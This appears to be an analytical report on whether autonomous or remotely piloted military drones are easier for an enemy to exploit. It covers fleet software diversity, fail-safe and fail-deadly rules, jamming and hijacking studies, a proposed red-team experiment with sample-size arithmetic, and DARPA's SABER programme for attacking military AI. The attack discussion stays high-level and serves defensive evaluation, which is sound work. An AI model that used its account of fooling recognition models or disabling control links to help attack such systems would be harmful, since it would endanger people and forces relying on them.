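Splitting a fleet among several versions of software has drawbacks that the calculation leaves out. Vignard describes a balance between diversity, which limits the damage from any one flaw, and uniform standards, which make it easier for systems to work together. Systems from different suppliers may behave unexpectedly when they interact, and testing them together is difficult, slow and expensive. An army with ten versions would ideally test all 45 pairs.

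The US Navy already has some variety. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled*, a blog post that reproduces a press account, describes a trial in which the same type of drone boat ran software from two companies, Anduril and L3Harris. Variety can keep a failure from spreading, but it doesn't stop the vehicles from getting in each other's way. The Japan Times (2025) describes a July 2025 test in which one drone boat stalled and another drove into its side and vaulted over the deck while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats, but the account doesn't establish that the mix of suppliers caused the crash.

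Building ten versions also means splitting the security budget ten ways. If less careful work doubled the enemy's chance of breaking each version to 4 percent, the average loss would rise from 20 drones to 40. The army would still be very unlikely to lose the whole fleet, but it would suffer smaller losses more often.

The versions must also be independent of one another. Software from ten companies may still run on the same operating system or use recognition models adapted from the same public model. If half of the 2 percent risk comes from a component that all ten versions share, the chance of losing all 1,000 drones is still about 1 percent, so the army has paid for ten versions and only halved its risk of total loss. Varying the parts that an enemy is most likely to attack may be more useful than varying everything. For example, an army could use several unrelated recognition models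 with one well-tested flight program.

### Limiting the harm

An owner can also limit what each vehicle can do if an attack succeeds. Scharre compares four weapons that home in on enemy radars, two of them hypothetical, and asks what would happen if their software mistook friendly radars for enemy ones.

| Weapon | Time in the air | What a faulty one could do |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile fired at a known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes | Hit one wrong target within its narrow view |
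| Harpy, a loitering munition that finds its own target | Over 2.5 hours | Hit one wrong target anywhere in a wide area |
| Drone that asks a person to approve each target | Potentially 8 to 24 hours | Fire one missile at a time, with a chance to stop after each |
| Drone that chooses its own targets | Potentially 8 to 24 hours | Continue until it runs out of missiles |

If an army launched 100 faulty Harpies together, they could hit up to 100 friendly radars, and the crews might be unable to recall them. A hundred faulty drones that chose their own targets and carried four missiles each could hit up to 400. A person who approves each target acts as what Scharre calls a circuit breaker between shots. Carrying less ammunition or flying for a shorter time would also reduce the harm, even without a communications link, but would make the weapon less useful.

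Jamming can affect a whole fleet's behaviour at once, because every vehicle that loses contact follows the same programmed rule. Scharre describes three such rules. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that a person has already approved. A "fail-dangerous" one can also use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one can attack new targets. If an enemy has corrupted the recognition software, jamming a fail-deadly fleet would let all its vehicles attack new targets without human approval, while a fail-safe fleet would still be limited to approved targets.

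Staged release limits how many vehicles one flaw can affect. The owner can install an update on 50 drones and watch them for a week before updating the other 950, or launch an attack in waves and check the results of each wave. This works well against accidental faults like the one in the Lattice boats. But a patient enemy could leave the test group alone and wait until the whole fleet had the flawed update.

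Giving each vehicle its own encryption key prevents the capture of one from exposing the rest. If 1,000 drones share a key, an enemy who extracts it from a wreck may be able to send commands to any of them. But even drones with separate keys usually check software updates with the same public key, so the owner must guard the matching secret key especially well, preferably on a computer with no network connection.

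Owners can also restrict where autonomy operates. In the trial that Isegoria describes, crews towed the boats out with their autonomy software disabled, and it was supposed to stay disabled until the boats were far enough from shore. An operator mistakenly sent a message that unlocked it early on one boat. The safeguard added afterwards was a physical button that cannot be operated by radio.

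## Why has no study settled the comparison?

The harm an enemy can do to a fleet depends on how often its attacks succeed. To compare autonomous and remotely piloted vehicles, researchers would need to measure that rate for the same vehicle doing the same job in both modes. No public study seems to have done this.

### What 1,899 studies cover

Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh's 2026 review is the most promising source because it covers aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles together. It draws on four searches of Scopus, a database of academic publications, for work published since 2015. The main search matched titles containing both a word for an uncrewed vehicle and a word such as "attack" or "jamming". The other three covered onboard software and protocols, communication links, and satellite navigation. The four searches returned 3,390 records, or 2,935 without duplicates.

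Two reviewers screened the titles and abstracts and excluded 1,035 records. They read another 16 in full because the abstracts didn't show whether to include them, and dropped one, which left 1,899. The reviewers agreed on 99 percent of the records other than those 16. Two of the four searches were about radio signals, so the collection probably leans towards jamming and spoofing.

Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh then sorted the studies by communication channel and by stage of the vehicle's life. They counted the titles that explicitly address each combination:

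| Channel | Before deployment | In operation | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 331 | 576 | 1 |
| Satellite | 58 | 178 | 0 |
| Wired or tethered | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Optical | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| Acoustic | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Radio and satellite links account for 95 percent of these entries. Ten entries cover underwater sound, and one covers the period after a mission, when an enemy may be taking a captured vehicle apart. A paper can discuss capture without mentioning it in the title.

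The review identifies five gaps. Four are technical: protecting maintenance and mission files, checking identities over very slow links, switching safely between links, and securing newer satellite services. The fifth, a scarcity of shared data connecting communications to mission outcomes, matters most for this comparison. To be useful here, the data would also have to include the operator's actions and changes in the vehicle's autonomy. The classified evaluations that the review leaves out may contain some of this data.

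In their review of 1,899 studies, Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh report none that attacked the same vehicle under both remote and autonomous control. Their codebook, the list of facts to record about each study, covers the vehicle type, component, attack and test setting, but not who or what was steering. One of the studies could therefore contain such a comparison that the review did not record.

### A drone attacked in both modes

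The closest published test seems to be by Mekdad, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones*. They jammed and hijacked a palm-sized Crazyflie quadcopter in a manual mode and in a mode they called autonomous. They wrote that most earlier studies had tested only manual mode. Both attacks cut the drone off from its ground station in both modes. The drone kept following its last command and stayed in the air in manual mode, but it crashed in autonomous mode.

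This is weak evidence against autonomy. The "autonomous" drone depended on its radio link as much as a piloted one would, because the program it followed sent commands over that link. Mekdad and colleagues attribute the crashes to the lack of a safe mode, so the test mostly shows how the drone responded when commands stopped arriving. They don't report how many times they repeated each attack. It is also unclear which result is worse for the owner, since the hijackers gained full control of the hovering drone but only brought the autonomous one down.

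Testing the same vehicle under remote control and autonomously is not difficult. *Duckiefloat* (2019) reports five runs in each mode of a blimp designed for underground spaces, with nobody attacking it. In both modes the blimp strayed about 0.3 m from its path, but the remotely controlled runs were 10 seconds faster and had fewer collisions. The researchers counted only the autonomous runs that reached the end of the track, which makes autonomy look better than it was. In a test with an attacker, the unfinished runs would matter most.

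### Autonomy is not one variable

Even with a good experiment, researchers would have to decide which kind of autonomy to test. If navigation, recognition and targeting can each be manual, supervised or autonomous, there are 27 possible combinations, and a result for one may not apply to the others. Remote control also varies, from an unencrypted analogue radio to a protected satellite link, and so do the pilots. The Ukrainian hit rates, for example, don't separate the effect of guidance software from the effects of pilot skill, targets and weather.

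Competing definitions make the comparison harder to settle, and measurements are scarce. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed research on trust in autonomous weapons, narrowing 10,354 studies to about 45. More than half of those are position papers, which argue for a view, and only one sets out to model how reliable a military drone is under attack. The review's topic was wider than exploitation, so these counts don't measure the whole field, but they suggest that the debate about autonomous weapons has produced many more arguments than measurements.

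### From a fooled component to a failed mission

Much of the research attacks a single component, such as a camera's recognition model or a satellite receiver. An attack that often succeeds against one component may have little effect on the mission. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks that caused more than 70 percent misdetection could still fail to affect the overall driving system. Tracking software, for instance, can remember an object that the detector misses for a few frames. An attack with a low success rate can still ruin a mission if it causes one false detection at the wrong moment. The paper therefore calls for closed-loop tests on real hardware, in which the vehicle acts on what it perceives and then must respond to the result.

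Some researchers do measure how attacks affect the whole journey. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes attacks in a simulator that were meant to make three complete driving programs stop or steer wrongly. The researchers scored the results by measures such as how much of the route each program completed. The drone controller in *ARMOR* completed an average of 88 percent of its missions under five kinds of attack, without a crash. But both studies compare autonomous systems with one another, so neither shows how a remote driver or pilot would have coped.

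Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues come closer to making the comparison in a table that rates attacks by likelihood and severity, with separate columns for manual and autonomous flight. These ratings can help an owner decide what to protect first, but they can't settle the comparison because they don't come from trials of one vehicle in both modes.

### What researchers test, and where

Simulation is much more common than field testing. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh's figures for test settings total 38 entries for simulation, 23 for laboratory experiments and only 10 for field tests. Simulated results can change greatly in physical tests. For example, the decals that hid some simulated vehicles hid no model cars once printed.

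Field tests of jamming are hard to arrange because the signals travel beyond the test range. In the United States, anyone who wants to interfere with GPS or communications needs approval under rules from the Defense Department and two civilian regulators, according to *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025). These rules matter for safety. *Director of GPS Innovation Alliance warns of risks to civilians* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a fatal aircraft crash near a military test range has raised concerns about the growing number of jamming and spoofing tests.

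Aircraft also dominate the research. Of the 22 earlier surveys that Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh list by vehicle type, 14 cover aircraft, three cover ground vehicles, three cover boats and two cover submarines. Findings about aircraft may not apply at sea, where a submerged vehicle may have to be either autonomous or connected to a cable.

Many of the aircraft studied are civilian. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* covers only drones that anyone can buy, and it describes just one of the 21 earlier surveys in its comparison table as covering military drones. Civilian drones are a reasonable stand-in for Ukraine's cheap FPV drones but a poor one for a Reaper, which has protected links and a much larger crew.

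### Secrecy, adaptation and missing totals

Armed forces have better data than academics, but they have good reasons to hide it whether an attack succeeded or failed. Either side may also hide a defence that works or exaggerate one that doesn't. The public cases are therefore a biased sample, and it is hard to tell whether the bias favours autonomous or remotely piloted vehicles.

Even an accurate measurement can go out of date quickly. Ukraine's GMLRS rockets hit far less often in 2025 than in 2022, so a careful trial in 2022 would have greatly overstated their accuracy in 2025. Captures and software updates could make results for autonomous vehicles outdated just as quickly.

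Incident counts usually omit the number of missions flown, so they don't give a rate. Suppose an army reports 30 hijackings of remotely piloted drones and 10 of autonomous ones. If it flew 30,000 missions with the first kind and 2,000 with the second, the autonomous drones had a third as many hijackings but five times the rate per mission (0.5 percent versus 0.1 percent). Reports of stray Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states also omit this total, since they count the drones that arrived but not all those Ukraine launched on similar routes. Jajcay's record of his team's sorties in the Donbas includes the uneventful ones, but the team flew only by hand, so the record has no autonomous flights to compare.

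### An experiment that could answer the question

A useful experiment would keep the aircraft, camera, radio and onboard computer the same and change only who or what controls them. It could compare four modes:

- A pilot steers for the whole flight.
- A pilot steers until software takes over for the final approach.
- The drone flies itself, but a person approves the target.
- The drone does everything itself with the control link off.

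The same red team would attack all four, with the same budget, equipment and preparation time. Choosing the mode of each flight at random would spread changes in the weather and the red team's growing experience evenly across the modes. Several pilots would have to take turns, or the results might reflect one person's skill.

Researchers would mainly measure whether the drone completed its mission. If it failed, they would record whether it had stopped, fallen into enemy hands or hit the wrong target. They would also need to fly it in each mode without an attacker, because a drone that fails 30 percent of the time even when no one attacks it would otherwise seem easy to exploit.

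The choice of attacks could decide the result. If the red team used a jammer of fixed power against every mode, the drone with its link off would probably do best. An enemy wouldn't jam a link that is off, so a second test should let the red team spend its budget on the best attack it can find for each mode. Autonomy might do much better than the other modes in the first test and worse in the second.

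### How many flights it would take

Suppose the red team succeeds on 10 percent of flights in one mode and 15 percent in another. The number of flights needed in each mode to detect that difference is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that does exist. With rates of 10 and 15 percent,

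n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 680

The number falls quickly as the difference grows:

| Success rates in the two modes | Flights needed in each mode |
|---|---|
| 10% and 12% | About 3,800 |
| 10% and 15% | About 680 |
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |

Testing four modes against five kinds of attack, with 680 flights for each combination, would take 13,600 flights. At 40 flights a day, that is 340 days of flying. If every flight used up an FPV drone with $500 of materials, the figure for Jajcay's team, the drones would cost $6.8 million. A defence ministry could afford that but might struggle to find a test range free for so long. The experiment would not be feasible with large surveillance aircraft.

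The calculation also assumes that each flight is an independent test. Flights on the same day share the same weather, crew and red team, so their results tend to be alike. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the number of flights by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of flights in a group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. For groups of 20 flights with ρ = 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, and 680 flights become almost 2,000. Software flaws are an extreme case. Once a red team finds one, it may work on every flight, so 680 flights by that team amount to little more than a single trial. Researchers would learn more by giving several red teams the same time to search and counting how many find a flaw.

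Very large differences, such as the one CSIS's interviewees reported for autonomous navigation, take far fewer flights to detect. If the true hit rates are 20 percent without it and 70 percent with it, the formula gives only 12 flights of each kind. The formula underestimates the number needed when samples are that small, but about 20 of each should be enough. Such a trial would take a few days and would at least show whether autonomous navigation raises hit rates under jamming. Ukraine or its suppliers may well have run one without publishing it.

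Small trials are much less useful for showing that a vehicle is safe. If an attack has a true success rate of p, the chance that it fails 30 times in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. At p = 0.095 that chance is still 5 percent, so zero successes in 30 attempts is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10 percent. When no attack succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. To rule out a rate above 1 percent, an owner would therefore need about 300 attacks, all of which failed.

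### Test ranges and red teams

Public trials have been far smaller. In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, invited five companies to a range in Alaska for four days. Simulated electronic warfare systems tried to jam the navigation and control links of their drones and radios. Albon reports that most of the companies had never flown their systems outside a laboratory, and at first they struggled to follow routes and keep hold of targets. Some of the failures were due to jamming and others to immature technology. Flights with the jammers switched off would help separate the two causes, but DIU was mainly looking for products ready for the armed forces.

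Most small companies have no access to a range with realistic jamming. DIU set up a team called the Range Strike Group to look for ways around this, starting with the policies that electronic warfare tests must satisfy. Access has since improved. In August 2026 the US Army opened four American ranges and a site in Morocco to private companies (Smith, 2026, *ATEC Opens Army Test Ranges to Industry*). *Army opens test ranges to private industry* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the Army wants to speed up testing of drones and counter-drone systems, among other weapons. By October the Air Force was working with the Army to open its ranges to approved firms too, according to *US Air Force, Army eye industry access on test ranges* (Seck, 2026).

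Large exercises bring drones and jammers together but aren't designed to isolate the effect of autonomy. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* describes a July 2026 exercise in California with more than 90 technologies, including autonomous vehicles and electronic warfare equipment. With so much changing at once, it would be very hard to tell how much the control mode mattered. Ground vehicles have had fewer such events, though *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* (Harper, 2026) reports plans for a joint demonstration in North Dakota in October.

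The programme closest to the experiment described above is DARPA's SABER, which aims to build a red team for military AI that can serve as a model for others. DARPA says that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risks remain largely unknown. Bastian (2025), who manages the programme, told potential contractors in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that the Pentagon had no testing ground where such a team could combine physical, digital and cyber attacks. He told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" and had neglected sensors, data links and the surroundings.

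SABER has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments. In the first, the red team tries to reduce the average speed of a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the second it tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Both measure what happens to the vehicle's task, which most academic studies don't. The programme's main score, however, rates the red team:

R = 1 ÷ (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

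P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the θs are weights that add up to one. If an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 12 km/h, P is 0.6. With equal weights and T and C both at 0.5, the score R is about 1.9. If the red team then cuts T and C to 0.3, R rises to 2.5, even though the vehicle is no slower. A higher score can therefore mean that attacks have become quicker and cheaper to produce without doing more damage.

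SABER also leaves out the main attack that autonomy is supposed to prevent, which is cutting the link between a vehicle and its remote pilot. The red team may use jamming or hacking to disrupt the AI, but Bastian's plan excludes using them for ordinary effects like cutting that link. The plan also includes no remotely piloted vehicles for comparison. It marks parts of the work as controlled or classified, so the most useful results may never become public.

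The programme still seems to be at an early stage. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, and more awards were possible, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The schedule allows four months of preparation before the first exercise. If the schedule started with that contract, the drone exercise would end in late 2027.

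Adding a remotely piloted mode to that exercise might not cost much more. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) sets a minimum of seven days for each experiment. Four seven-day experiments with 40 flights a day would provide 1,120 flights, or 560 in each mode. If the flights were independent and all tested the same kind of attack, that would be enough to distinguish a 10 percent success rate from a 16 percent one. The red team would also need permission to jam the pilot's link.
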